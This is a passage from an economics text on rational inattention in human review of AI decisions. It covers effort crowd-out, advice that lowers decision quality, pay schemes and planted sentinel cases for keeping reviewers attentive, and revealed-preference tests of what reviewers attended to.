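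Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2023), in *Human and Machine*, add a machine to the rational inattention model. The machine gives a person accurate but sometimes incomplete information, which takes no effort to absorb. The person can then learn more before choosing between two actions, with effort proportional to the expected reduction in Shannon entropy. There are two possible states, and a correct choice is worth the same in both. They prove that the machine's input always improves the overall accuracy of decisions but may make one type of error more common.

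The reviewer for whom B and K are both 1 and λ is 0.5 shows why accuracy cannot fall. If she reads at all, she ends up right in 88.1% of cases, whatever her prior. If she is already surer than that, she doesn't read, and she is right as often as her prior implies. With p again the probability that the refusal is wrong, her accuracy is

max{p, 1 − p, 1/(1 + exp(−1/λ))}

A graph of her accuracy against p is flat in the middle and rises towards both ends. A tool that sorts files into groups gives her a different belief p for each group. Because of the graph's shape, her average accuracy across the groups is never lower than her accuracy without the tool.

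At one hypothetical office, 40% of refusals are wrong, and such a tool identifies half of the wrong ones with certainty but gives no verdict on the rest. At another, 10% are wrong, and the tool clears 500 of every 1,000 refusals as certainly correct. The results below come from Matějka and McKay's choice formula, which Boyacı and colleagues use.

| Error rate and tool | Misses per 1,000 | False overrides per 1,000 | Accuracy | Attention, nats per decision |
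|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, no tool | 75 | 44 | 88.1% | 0.308 |
| 40%, tool finds half the errors | 79 | 16 | 90.5% | 0.158 |
| 10%, no tool | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 0 |
| 10%, tool clears half the files | 53 | 6 | 94.0% | 0.068 |

At the first office, the tool finds 200 wrong refusals, but more wrong refusals stand than before. Only 25% of the other 800 refusals are wrong, so the reviewer becomes more willing to accept them. Overall accuracy rises because the reviewer overturns fewer correct refusals, which outweighs the extra missed errors, but wrongly refused claimants as a group do slightly worse. The reviewer's attention also falls by about half. This is *effort crowd-out*, a fall in a person's own information gathering when a machine supplies a prediction.

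The tool at the second office instead increases the reviewer's effort. Without it, she accepts everything unread, because the error rate of 10% is below her no-attention threshold of 11.9%. The tool leaves her 500 files with an error rate of 20%, and she starts to read them. Boyacı and colleagues find that machine input raises effort when people are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking. A reviewer with a λ of 0.2 would already have been reading the files, and the same tool would reduce her attention from 0.285 nats per decision to 0.230.

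### When advice stops further inquiry

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, examine how far this reassuring result extends. They measure decision quality by the payoff from the final action and leave out the attention cost, which the decision maker often bears privately. They find the best way of gathering information at each possible belief, then plot the expected payoff from the resulting actions against that belief. If the graph is convex everywhere, advice can never lower decision quality on average. Otherwise, some advice with only two possible messages will lower it.

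With two states, the graph is convex for any set of actions, any payoffs and any uniformly posterior-separable cost. Without further information, the payoff from the best action is a convex function of the belief. Where the person gathers information, a straight line between two points on that curve replaces the section between them, and the graph stays convex.

The guarantee doesn't cover a fixed cost for opening a file, which lies outside this class. Suppose that opening a file costs the reviewer 0.15 units and always reveals the truth, and that B and K are both 1. At an error rate of 20%, she opens every file and catches every error. If a tool then identifies half of the errors, the error rate among the other files falls to 100/900, or 11.1%. Opening one is no longer worth 0.15, so she stops, and 100 wrong refusals per thousand files get through. Claimants therefore can't rely on the two-state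 result if the costs at a claims desk are mostly of this kind.

With three states, harm is possible even under the Shannon cost. In Chen and colleagues' example, a doctor decides whether to treat patients. Of these patients, 30% are at low risk, 60% have a condition that makes treatment harmful, and 10% are severely ill. Treatment has a payoff of 1 for low-risk patients, −3 for those it would harm and 3 for the severely ill. Withholding it has a payoff of 0, and the doctor's λ is 1.

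Without advice, the doctor investigates and treats 22.8% of patients. We can use the choice formula to work out which patients these are and, from that, what happens when an AI identifies every severe case perfectly but gives no further information.

| Patients per 1,000 | Payoff from treating each | Treated without advice | Treated with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at low risk | 1 | 133 | 0 |
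| 600 whom treatment harms | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| 100 severely ill | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Total payoff | | 364 | 300 |

The advice saves the 14 severe cases that the doctor would have missed. But once the AI has ruled out severe illness, treatment has a two in three chance of being harmful, and further investigation could gain at most 1, by identifying a low-risk patient. That is no longer worth the effort, so the doctor stops investigating and leaves the low-risk patients untreated. Decision quality falls by 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300 per patient.

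The doctor is still better off with the AI. Investigating without advice had an attention cost of 0.244 per patient, which left a net value of 0.120, compared with 0.300 with the AI. A doctor in this position would praise the tool in a satisfaction survey, having made no error in reasoning. Chen and colleagues suggest that organisations log follow-up tests, record reviews and searches as well as final decisions.

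Chen and colleagues show that whenever harmful advice exists, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first lowers decision quality and then raises it. In this example, quality would fall from 364 to 300 per thousand patients as the AI came to identify severe cases more often. A full diagnosis for every patient would raise it to 600, but the AI would have to supply full diagnoses in about 21% of cases to bring it back to 364. Making advice easier to understand can also do harm, because people who find advice hard to interpret may ignore it and investigate for themselves.

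### Attention that moves to the wrong distinction

Advice can also redirect attention without stopping it. Chen and colleagues give the example of a triage worker who sorts cases into three urgent categories and one routine category. A correct label is worth 30 for an urgent case and 5 for a routine one, and a wrong label is worth nothing. Each urgent category contains 12.7% of cases, and the routine one 62%. Attention takes a lot of effort, with λ set to 100.

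Without advice, the worker never uses the routine label, because a blind guess at one of the urgent categories is worth more (0.127 × 30 = 3.8) than a blind guess at routine (0.62 × 5 = 3.1). The worker uses all of their limited attention to tell the urgent categories apart, and decision quality is 4.594 per case.

An AI now sorts the cases into two groups. The larger group contains 80% of the cases, and the share of routine cases in it rises to 70%. The worker starts using the routine label in this group and, according to the choice formula, applies it to about 85% of the group's cases. The share of the group's urgent cases that get the right label drops from 40% to 7%. In the smaller group, where 30% of cases are routine, the worker works as before.

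Overall decision quality falls by only 0.6%, to 4.567, because the worker now labels many routine cases correctly. But the share of all urgent cases with the right label falls from 40% to about 19%. An average can therefore hide most of the change, and Chen and colleagues recommend checking accuracy for each class separately.

They also prove that this can't happen under Shannon costs if a correct label is worth the same in every category, or if there are only three categories. The treatment example doesn't contradict this, because a doctor choosing between two actions for three kinds of patient isn't matching a label to each kind. These results show that advice can cause harm, but they don't estimate how often real advice does. They also assume that the person knows exactly how reliable the advice is.

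### Paying people to check a reliable system

The models so far give the reviewer her own payoffs, but an agency usually has to supply them through pay or supervision. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a *human-AI contracting paradox*, which the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative summarises. As the AI errs less often, people spend more of their effort checking correct outputs, and an organisation has to pay them more to keep checking. The organisation may then delay adopting the AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or use a less reliable one, even if a person working with the better AI would make the best decisions.

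Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the mathematics. An AI gives a wrong output with probability p. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a cost c(e), and corrects a wrong output with probability q(e). If she misses the error she submits the AI's output, so the final output is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

The agency can't observe her effort. Suppose that it pays her R for each correct output, and that she cares only about average pay and effort. She gains Rpq(e) from effort, because effort changes her pay only when the AI is wrong. In the simple case where q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, she maximises Rpe − e²/2, so she chooses

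e = Rp

To get an effort of 0.5, the agency must set R at 5 if the AI errs in 10% of cases, at 50 if it errs in 1%, and at 500 if it errs in 0.1%. The agency pays her nearly all of this money for outputs that the AI got right. At an error rate of 1%, the agency pays about 50 units per task and she corrects one error in every 200 tasks, which comes to almost 10,000 units per corrected error.

Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear pay scheme based on accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least a constant divided by p. The fixed effort of opening a file led to the same 1/p rule for much the same reason, because in both cases the person has to commit effort before learning whether there is anything to find.

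The problem remains under more elaborate schemes, such as checking a random sample, comparing reviewers with one another, or giving a bonus for high accuracy over a whole batch. Yin and colleagues prove that, for a batch of a given size, the required payment still grows without limit as p approaches zero, provided that it depends only on which final outputs are correct and never falls when more of them are. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the lower bound they prove rises with log(1/p), so each tenfold fall in the error rate adds the same amount to it. The required payment may be well above this bound.

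The assumption that pay can't fall below zero matters a great deal. At a 1% error rate, fining the reviewer 50 units for each wrong output would give her the same incentive as paying her 50 for each correct one, and at an effort of 0.5 her fines would average only 0.25 per task. But few employees would accept such large fines, particularly since some errors are impossible to spot.

Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find a related effect when people and AI do different parts of an investment project. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. Firms then have to pay workers a larger premium over what would compensate them for their effort.

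### Planting errors in the queue

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to reward effort on cases where the AI is certainly wrong. The agency makes a random share ρ of tasks into *sentinel cases*, cases with a known machine error that it places in the reviewer's queue. She earns a bonus b for each one she corrects, but doesn't know which they are. Her expected gain is

ρ q(e) b − c(e) = ρbe − e²/2

and her best effort is

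e = ρb

Her effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. If one task in twenty is a sentinel case and the bonus is 10, her effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. She puts the same effort into every task, so she corrects half of the sentinel cases and half of the real errors. The expected bonus is 0.05 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.25 per task, twice her effort cost of 0.125.

| AI's error rate | Expected pay per task, accuracy pay | Expected bonus per task, sentinel cases | Bonuses paid per real error corrected |
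|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 0.25 | 5.3 |
| 1% | 50 | 0.25 | 53 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.25 | 526 |

With sentinel cases, the bonus bill stays the same as the AI improves, but the reviewer has fewer real errors to find. The cost of each correction therefore still rises tenfold whenever the error rate falls tenfold. An agency that values a corrected refusal at 100 units would find this scheme worth running at an error rate of 1%, but not at 0.1%.

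An agency could plant fewer cases and offer larger bonuses. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, this makes no difference, because planting 1% of cases with a bonus of 50 also gives an effort of 0.5 and an expected bonus of 0.25 per task. If she dislikes risk, the agency pays more. Suppose she values a bonus b at only √b. To get the same effort, the agency must offer a bonus of 100 when it plants 5% of cases, which averages 2.5 per task, and a bonus of 2,500 when it plants 1%, which averages 12.5.

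Planting more sentinel cases also means that reviewers spend more time on cases the agency has already solved. Yin and colleagues work out the best rate of sentinel cases for an organisation that wants to estimate an average from labelled data. With a bonus of 10, a fixed fee of 0.25 per task and negligible costs for preparing the sentinel cases, their formula gives a rate of 4.8%. In tests on survey and protein data, a design that also chose which items to label cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 70 to 80%. Those tests assumed that q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so they don't show how real reviewers would respond.

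The scheme works only if reviewers cannot recognise the planted cases without checking them. If they could, the reviewer in the example would put full effort into the planted cases and none into the rest, and the agency would record a catch rate of 100% while every real error got through. Yin and colleagues suggest creating these cases by altering the AI's correct outputs or reusing its past mistakes. Altered outputs are easy to produce but may not resemble the AI's natural errors, whereas past mistakes are realistic but limited in number. Reviewers need to know how many cases the agency plants and what the bonus is, since they choose their effort in response.

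The planted errors must also be as hard to find as the real ones. If the same effort catches real errors only half as often, a reviewer who corrects 50% of the planted errors corrects only 25% of the real ones, and the agency will think its reviewers correct twice as many real errors as they do. In the model, full effort catches every error, but in practice no bonus will help a reviewer notice wages that were never recorded. Yin and colleagues also assume that effort improves accuracy in the same, known way for all reviewers.

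The model leaves out false overrides, because its reviewer changes an output only when she has found an error. This assumption suits tasks with many possible answers, where a person can't correct a label without working out the right one. But a benefits reviewer can only accept or override, so she could collect every bonus by overriding every decision without reading it. To prevent this, the agency would also have to plant refusals it knows to be correct and penalise her for overturning them.

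Planted errors could encourage attention even without a bonus, because they raise the error rate that the reviewer faces. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, the agency would need to plant errors in about 11% of the queue to raise that rate above the no-attention threshold of the reviewer with B = K = 1 and λ = 0.5. Even this assumes that she cares as much about catching a planted error as a real one.

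### Choosing a less accurate AI

An organisation that can't reward effort directly might instead change the AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer whose AI finds the employer's preferred option with probability E and otherwise recommends nothing. A human agent chooses how hard to search before knowing whether the AI has succeeded. The employer values the agent's preferred option at a fraction α of its own.

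Suppose that the agent has the final say, as a reviewer does, and is equally happy with the AI's choice. With an effort cost of e²/2 and a payoff of 1 from a good option, the agent searches with effort e = 1 − E. The agent finds an option with probability 1 − E, and the employer gets α. With probability E the agent finds nothing and falls back on the AI, which succeeds with probability E and gives the employer 1. The employer's expected payoff is therefore

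α(1 − E) + E²

If α is 0.8, the employer gets 0.80 with no AI and 0.64 with an AI that succeeds 40% of the time. It gets 0.80 again only when the AI's success rate reaches 80%. If the best available AI succeeds 70% of the time, the employer gets 0.73 with it and would do better without it. Athey and colleagues call the danger falling "asleep at the wheel". Giving the AI the final say increases this danger, because the agent's findings then matter only when the AI fails.

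The result depends on how strongly effort responds to the AI. In this example, each percentage point of AI reliability reduces the agent's effort by a full point. Athey and colleagues show that if effort responds weakly enough, the employer always prefers the better AI. The same is true if the agent's preferences are far enough from the employer's, because the agent's effort is then worth little.

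They also consider an employer who deliberately biases the AI towards options that the agent dislikes. The agent then works harder to avoid falling back on the AI's recommendations. In a benefits office, bad recommendations would reach real claimants whenever the reviewer failed to find something better. Sentinel cases also use deliberate errors to keep people alert, but the agency knows the right answer to each and can make sure no claimant suffers.

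Bastani and Cachon point to a less drastic alternative, an AI with predictable weaknesses. An AI that errs in 1% of cases might make all its errors in a recognisable 5% of them, such as claims with recalculated earnings. The error rate in that group would be 20%, and the payment per correct output needed for an effort of 0.5 would fall from 50 to 2.5. The agency would make that payment only within the group, so its average cost across the whole queue would be about 0.11 per case. The saving depends on the errors staying where reviewers expect them, because reviewers would have no reason to check ordinary claims if the AI began to fail on those.

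## Tests on choice data that reveal what a person attended to

The models so far predict what a reviewer will do from her payoffs and attention cost. An agency instead sees what its reviewers did and wants to know how much they learned from the files and whether better pay would make them learn more.

### What an override rate leaves out

Caplin gives the example of someone who picks an orange when an apple is also available. The choice shows a preference for oranges only if the person noticed the apple.

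Override rates are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose that 500 of an AI's 1,000 decisions are wrong and a reviewer overrides 400 of the 1,000. Very different reviewers could have produced this record.

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions overridden | Right decisions overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides 400 at random | 200 | 200 |
| Reads the files but makes mistakes | 300 | 100 |
| Recognises every error but ignores 100 small ones | 400 | 0 |

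State-dependent choice data distinguish these reviewers because overrides of wrong decisions are counted separately from overrides of right ones. Psychologists have long used such data. In the 1830s Ernst Weber placed the heavier of two weights in one of a person's hands, chosen at random, and asked what the person felt, so he knew the right answer every time.

Even these data don't fully separate attention from preference. Someone who overlooked the 100 small errors would produce the same data as someone who saw them and didn't care. The tests therefore also require information about the reviewer's payoffs. If she earns the same for every correct judgement and cares only about her earnings, she has no reason to ignore an error she recognises, so she must have missed any error she let through.

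### The belief behind each action

Suppose an agency audits a reviewer on cases whose correct outcome it already knows. She knows that half of the AI's decisions in the audit are wrong. She earns $1 for each correct judgement and nothing for an incorrect one. She catches 60% of the wrong decisions and accepts 80% of the right ones, so her overall accuracy is 70%. Of all the cases, she correctly rejects 30%, wrongly accepts 20%, correctly accepts 40% and wrongly rejects 10%.

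| | AI was wrong | AI was right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer overrides | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Reviewer accepts | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, show how to recover a person's beliefs from such a table. Let P(a, ω) be the share of cases in which she takes action a and the true state is ω, and let P(a) be the share in which she takes action a in any state. The *revealed posterior* is

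P(ω | a) = P(a, ω)/P(a)

The AI is wrong in 0.30/0.40 = 75% of the cases this reviewer overrides and 0.20/0.60 = 33% of the cases she accepts. If she updates by Bayes' rule, these must be her average beliefs that the AI is wrong when she takes each action.

Her belief in a particular case may differ greatly from the average. Suppose she opens only 40% of the files, judges those perfectly, and overrides a third of the unopened ones at random. She would still catch 60% of the errors and accept 80% of the right decisions. But she would be certain that the AI was wrong in half of her overrides and only 50% confident in the other half, for an average of 75%.

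She would then have learned 0.277 nats per case, while the revealed posteriors contain only 0.086. Caplin and Dean prove that the revealed posteriors set a lower limit on the reviewer's information, because adding noise to what she knew would produce them.

### No Improving Action Switches

Caplin and Martin (2015), in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, provide a test of whether a person acted sensibly on what she knew. Their condition, No Improving Action Switches (NIAS), holds if she could not have gained by replacing one action with another every time she took it. For every action a that she takes and every alternative b,

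Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(b, ω)

The reviewer's overrides earned her $0.30, averaged over all the cases in the audit. Accepting those decisions instead would have earned her $0.10. Her acceptances earned $0.40, and overriding those decisions would have earned $0.20. Neither switch would have raised her earnings, so she satisfies NIAS.

NIAS does not require her to learn anything. A reviewer who tossed a coin for every case would also satisfy it, because half of the decisions under review are wrong, so someone who has read nothing can do no better.

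Whether NIAS holds also depends on how much each mistake matters. As before, let B be the gain from overriding a wrong decision instead of accepting it, and K the gain from accepting a right one instead of overriding it. NIAS holds if the probability of error is at least K/(B + K) when the reviewer overrides and at most K/(B + K) when she accepts. With revealed posteriors of 75% and 33%, any value of B between a third of K and twice K satisfies both conditions. The reviewer could therefore mind misses twice as much as false overrides and still pass a test that sets B equal to K.

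An audit in which half the decisions are wrong is a poor guide to how often a reviewer's overrides will be correct when few decisions are wrong. Suppose the AI errs in 5% of live cases and the reviewer overrides 60% of wrong decisions and 20% of correct ones, as she did in the audit. Of 1,000 decisions, she would override 30 of the 50 wrong ones and 190 of the 950 correct ones. Only 30 of her 220 overrides, or about 14%, would be correct.

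If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she now violates NIAS, because accepting those 220 decisions would have made her right about 190 of them instead of 30. Her overall accuracy is 79%, whereas a colleague who accepted every decision without reading it would reach 95%.

Such a failure has two natural explanations. She may have the wrong prior, since her rates would satisfy NIAS if she believed that between 25% and 67% of the decisions were wrong. Or she may care much more about misses, since her rates would also satisfy NIAS if B were between 6.3 and 38 times K. Her choices alone don't show which is right. In the benefits office B was 4 times K, which isn't enough to justify so many overrides.

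A rationally inattentive reviewer who knew that errors had become rarer would catch a different share of them. An agency therefore shouldn't use her catch rate on a balanced test to predict how many errors she will catch in the live queue.

### No Improving Attention Cycles

Suppose the agency repeats the audit but now pays $5 for each correct judgement. The reviewer catches 85% of the errors and accepts 85% of the right decisions. Caplin and Dean's No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC) condition tests whether she used her attention where it was worth most. It holds if no reassignment of the observed attention among decision problems would raise the total payoff.

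To state it exactly, let Pⱼ be the choice data from problem j and uⱼ the payoffs in that problem. The value in problem j of the information revealed by data P is

G(P, j) = Σ_a max_b Σ_ω P(a, ω) uⱼ(b, ω)

This is what the reviewer would earn in problem j if she had that information and took the best action at each revealed posterior. NIAC requires that, for any sequence of problems from 1 to J,

Σⱼ G(Pⱼ, j) ≥ Σⱼ G(Pⱼ₊₁, j)

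where problem J + 1 is problem 1 again. The two audits give four values per case.

| | Information from the $1 audit | Information from the $5 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Value when a correct judgement earns $1 | $0.70 | $0.85 |
| Value when a correct judgement earns $5 | $3.50 | $4.25 |

Her actual attention is worth $0.70 + $4.25 = $4.95. If she had swapped it between the audits, it would have been worth $0.85 + $3.50 = $4.35, so NIAC holds. When audits differ only in the pay rate, as here, NIAC means that accuracy must not fall as pay rises.

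Caplin and Dean give a numerical example of a violation, restated here as two audits in which half of the decisions are wrong. In the first audit, a reviewer earns $10 for accepting a right decision and $20 for overriding a wrong one, and she judges two thirds of each kind correctly. In the second, she earns $10 for either, and she judges three quarters of each kind correctly. Her choices satisfy NIAS in both audits, but she learns less in the first, where information is worth more. Her expected earnings from the two audits total $17.50, and they would rise to $17.92 if she swapped her accuracy rates between them. No attention cost can explain these choices if it is the same in both audits.

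If a reviewer chooses her attention by weighing its value against some cost, her choices must satisfy both NIAS and NIAC. Caplin and Dean prove the converse, that if the data satisfy both conditions, at least one attention cost would make the observed choices optimal. The proof uses a 1957 result by Koopmans and Beckmann on assignment problems. If the observed match between audits and information gives the highest total payoff, there are prices for information at which no switch would be worthwhile, and these prices can serve as the attention costs.

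The same reasoning puts limits on the reviewer's attention cost. With the information she gathered in the $5 audit, she would have earned $0.15 more per case in the $1 audit. She chose not to gather it there, so the extra attention must cost her at least $0.15 per case. With only the information from the $1 audit, she would have earned $0.75 less per case in the $5 audit, so the extra attention must cost her at most $0.75.

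Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2021) prove that NIAC is equivalent to the existence of costs that satisfy every such pairwise comparison. They also show that NIAC is a special case of the tests that economists have applied to consumers' purchases since Sydney Afriat's work in 1967. In their more general version, the weight that a person puts on payoffs relative to attention can differ between problems.

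The test is much easier to pass if the weight can vary. Suppose the reviewer had been 85% accurate at $1 and 70% accurate at $5, which violates NIAC. Her choices could still be consistent with the general version if a dollar mattered at least five times as much to her, relative to effort, in the $1 audit. That might happen if the agency ran the $5 audit at the end of an exhausting shift, so the agency should run both audits under the same conditions.

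### No Improving Switches

NIAC doesn't distinguish a cost of attention from a fixed capacity, because Caplin and Dean allow the cost of some information to be infinite. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter condition that does distinguish them. It applies to a person who has a fixed set of ways to learn and chooses the one that gives the highest reward in each problem. A better reward can change which one she chooses, but it can't add to the set. Sims's fixed capacity is one model of this type.

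Their condition, No Improving Switches (NIS), holds if, for every pair of problems i and j,

Σ_a Σ_ω Pᵢ(a, ω) uᵢ(a, ω) ≥ G(Pⱼ, i)

The left side is what the person earned in problem i. The right side is what she could have earned there with the information she gathered in problem j. If i and j are the same problem, the condition reduces to NIAS. Caplin, Martin and colleagues prove that choices satisfy NIS if and only if some fixed set of ways to learn could have produced them.

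The audited reviewer's choices violate this condition. At $1 she earned $0.70 per case, but the information she gathered at $5 would have earned her $0.85. A reviewer with fixed capacity could have used that information at $1 with no extra effort, and so would have done so. NIAC still holds because swapping the information between the two audits would have gained her $0.15 per case at $1 but lost her $0.75 at $5.

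NIS is a strict condition when only the scale of pay changes, because it then requires accuracy to be the same at every pay rate. Caplin, Martin and colleagues propose two measures of how badly a person violates it. The first is the largest gain available from a switch as a share of the most anyone could earn in that problem, here 0.15/1.00 = 15%. The second is the person's actual earnings as a share of what they would have earned with the best switch, here 0.70/0.85 = 82%.

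A higher catch rate doesn't by itself violate NIS. Suppose the agency still pays $1 for accepting a right decision but raises the reward for catching an error to $3. The reviewer now catches 90% of errors instead of 60%, but accepts only 45% of right decisions instead of 80%. She earns an average of $1.575 per case, compared with $1.50 if she had made the best use of her information from the $1 audit. In the $1 audit, she would have earned $0.675 with her new information instead of $0.70. Swapping the information wouldn't have raised her earnings in either audit, so someone with a fixed capacity for attention could have made both sets of choices. In that case, the higher reward would have shifted her attention towards avoiding missed errors and lowered the evidence she required to call a decision wrong, without necessarily increasing her total attention.

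If accuracy stays the same when pay rises, the agency can't conclude that the reviewer has a fixed capacity. She may already have been doing her best at the lower rate, or the raise may have been too small to justify more effort. In most of the laboratory tasks that Caplin, Martin and colleagues re-examined, the choices were inconsistent with fixed capacity.

A violation is also evidence only about the task under test. A reviewer may divide a fixed total capacity for attention between the audit and her emails. If better pay leads her to ignore the emails, her audit accuracy will rise and she will violate NIS there, even though her total attention hasn't changed.

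### Recovering the attention cost

With two pay rates, the agency can say only that the extra attention costs between $0.15 and $0.75. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics*, get a more precise figure by treating accuracy like a firm's output. A competitive firm expands production until the cost of one more unit equals the price, so its supply curve also shows its marginal cost. Similarly, a reviewer improves her accuracy until the last percentage point costs her as much as it earns.

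If A(π) is her accuracy when a correct judgement earns π, her attention cost at a pay rate of π₀ is

π₀A(π₀) − ∫₀^π₀ A(π) dπ

The first term is her expected pay. The integral is the area under the curve of accuracy against pay, which equals her expected pay minus the attention cost. When correct judgements earn different rewards, the same formula applies with her average reward, measured at a fixed pay scale, in place of accuracy.

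Suppose the reviewer's accuracy rises in a straight line from 70% when she is paid $1 per correct decision to 85% when she is paid $5. Her expected pay per case rises from $0.70 to $4.25, an increase of $3.55. The area under the line between the two pay rates is 4 × 0.775 = $3.10, which is her gain after subtracting the cost of the extra attention. That cost is therefore equivalent to $3.55 − $3.10 = $0.45 per case.

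In practice, an agency could test only a few rates. If it also tested $3 and found an accuracy of 77.5%, the limits would narrow from $0.15–0.75 to $0.30–0.60. It could also assume a shape for the curve and fit it to the data, as Caplin, Csaba and colleagues do in their experiment, but the result would then depend on the assumed shape.

Two reviewers can be equally accurate but put in very different amounts of effort. A reviewer with clearer files might also reach 85% at $5 but already be at 84% at $1. The extra attention would cost her between one and five cents per case. The agency could not tell the two reviewers apart from their accuracy in the $5 audit alone.

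The formula gives an attention cost of zero when pay is zero, whatever the reviewer's accuracy. But many people are attentive without a bonus, out of habit or conscience, and may find it tiring. The estimate therefore leaves out this effort, which Caplin, Csaba and colleagues suggest may be important to uncover.

The method requires scaling the reward precisely. Doubling a cash bonus may not double its value to the person receiving it, so experimenters often pay in chances of winning a fixed prize. Random checks can scale rewards in a similar way at work. If an agency paid $10 for each correct judgement it checked, checking 10% of cases would offer an average of $1 per correct judgement, and checking 50% would offer $5. Caplin, Csaba and colleagues point to a field experiment in Zambia in which workers who sorted beans made fewer errors when their work was monitored.

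### Which options a person considered

Other tests concern which options a person considered rather than what she learned about the case. These tests don't require the analyst to know the right answer. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) models a person who picks her favourite from the options she considers, which may not be all the options available. The main assumption is that removing an option she wasn't considering doesn't change which others she considers.

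Suppose a reviewer can accept a decision, override it or refer it to a supervisor, and she accepts. If the agency removes the option to refer and she then overrides the same decision, she must have been considering referral, because removing an option she had ignored would not have changed her choice. Since she considered referral and still accepted, she must prefer accepting to referring.

People don't always consider the same options, even in identical situations. Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A Random Attention Model*, therefore let consideration vary at random. Let μ(T | S) be the probability that a person considers exactly the options in T when the options in S are available. They assume that, for any option x in S but not in T,

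μ(T | S) ≤ μ(T | S without x)

Removing an option can't make a person less likely to consider a set of options that didn't include it. Suppose a reviewer accepts 70% of decisions when she can refer them and 60% when she can't. Removing referral can't have made acceptances in which she wasn't considering it rarer, so these made up at most 60% of decisions when referral was available. In at least 10% of those decisions, she must have considered referral and chosen to accept.

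Without some such assumption, choices reveal nothing about preferences. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that an analyst could explain any choice by supposing that the person considered only the option she picked. Even with the assumption, the tests often reveal little, because they rely on people changing their choice when an option they didn't choose is removed. *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2023) applied the standard model to experimental data and could recover no preferences for 63% of participants.

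They learned more by assuming that people always consider at least two options. This revealed some preferences for every participant and, on average, about a third of those that assuming full attention would have revealed. Less than 1% of the participants who fitted the standard model failed to fit the stricter one. But the assumption suits oversight poorly, because the worry there is that reviewers consider no option except accepting.

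These tests are also no use when a reviewer can only accept or override. Removing the option she didn't choose leaves only the one she did, so her choice can't change. The tests are better suited to someone choosing among several actions that an AI agent proposes, or to a recruiter working from a ranked list of candidates.

### What the tests need

All the tests based on state-dependent data require the agency to know the truth about each case. It can reinvestigate cases or plant sentinel cases, whose errors it already knows. The truth has to come from a source other than the reviewer's own judgement, or she will always appear to be right.

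The agency also needs to know what the reviewer believed about the error rate beforehand. An experimenter can tell her the rate. In the field, Caplin suggests using the observed frequency of each state, provided that successive cases are independent. This wouldn't work if a faulty data feed produced errors in clusters, because a reviewer who had just found one error would have reason to expect another.

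The conditions apply to underlying probabilities, which a sample only estimates, so the number of cases matters. An agency would need about 115 cases at each pay rate, half of them errors, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 85% at the 5% significance level. For a rise from 70% to 73%, it would need more than 3,000. It would also need more cases if errors are rare. Estimating a 60% catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 92 errors, or around 1,850 cases if the AI errs in 5% of them.

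Agencies may pool reviewers to get enough cases, but the average may not describe any individual reviewer. If half the reviewers guess and the other half are 90% accurate, the office as a whole is 70% accurate. Better pay might then have no effect on the reviewers who most need to improve.

NIAS requires only one set of payoffs, but NIAC and NIS reveal something about attention only if the incentives vary while everything else stays the same. If reviewers also have more time or clearer files in the $5 audit, even a person with fixed capacity could do better there. Caplin, Martin and colleagues recommend giving each person every pay rate in random order, so that differences in accuracy don't come from differences between people.

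### Clicks, eye movements and response times

The reviewer opened 40% of the files and judged those perfectly, but a reviewer who opened every file and only partly understood each one could have produced exactly the same choice data. The agency would have to check the file logs to tell which kind of reviewer it had.

One way to track what people look at is to hide each piece of information behind a box on a screen and record which boxes they open. In a 2002 study of strategic games that Caplin describes, Johnson and colleagues found that many players never uncovered the other players' payoffs, so they couldn't have taken those payoffs into account. Eye-tracking gives similar evidence without the boxes. In a 2011 study by Reutskaja and colleagues, people almost always chose an item they had already looked at.

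Both methods are better at ruling attention out than at confirming it. A reviewer who never opened a document can't have learned the facts in it unless she saw them elsewhere. But a reviewer who opened it may not have been paying attention, and if the agency starts rewarding clicks, she also has a reason to open files without reading them.

Response times have a similar weakness. In the experiment by Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, participants looked at 24 shapes and judged whether more of them had seven sides or nine. About half of the 814 participants finished all 40 rounds in under five minutes, and as a group they did no better than chance, so very short times were a good sign of inattention.

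Among the rest, the researchers compared average times across levels of pay and difficulty. The attention cost estimated from people's choices correlated at 0.80 with mean response time and 0.88 with median response time. Accuracy correlated much more weakly with response time, at 0.44 for the mean and 0.56 for the median. Response time was therefore a fairly good guide to effort but a poorer guide to accuracy. A reviewer who spends a long time on a file may be checking it carefully or may be struggling to understand it.

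Asking people what they believe can show differences that their actions don't. The reviewer who opened 40% of the files would report certainty about some overrides and complete uncertainty about others, while a reviewer who half-understood every file might report about 75% confidence in each. Researchers can also ask for provisional answers. In a 2015 experiment that Caplin describes, Agranov and colleagues paid players for their choices throughout a three-minute game. Many players made steadily better choices as they came to understand the game, but a large minority kept switching without improving. In a benefits office, a reviewer could give a provisional verdict before seeing the AI's decision and another after each document, which would show what changed her mind. The extra questions would take up some of her attention, so an agency would probably want to ask them only in a sample of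 cases.

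## Laboratory tests of whether attention responds to incentives
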